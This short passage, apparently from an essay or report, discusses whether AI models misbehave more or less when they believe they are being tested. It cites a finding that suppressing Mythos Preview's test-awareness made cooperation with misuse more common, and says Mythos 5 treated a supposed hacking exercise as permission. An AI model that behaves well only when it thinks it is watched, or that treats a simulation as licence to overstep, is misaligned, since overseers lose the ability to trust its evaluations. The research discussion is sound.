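If models behave better when they think they are being tested, the published rates of misbehavior are too low. Some evidence suggests they do. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represents Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, some kinds of misbehavior, such as cooperating with misuse, became modestly more common. The September experiments suggest the rates could instead be too high. In those experiments, models behaved worst when they thought nothing around them was real, so a model that recognized the simulation might have been less careful than it would be in real use. The direction of the error probably depends on what kind of test the model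 thinks it is in. Mythos 5 thought it was in a hacking exercise and took that as permission, whereas a model that suspects someone is checking its alignment has a reason to be careful.
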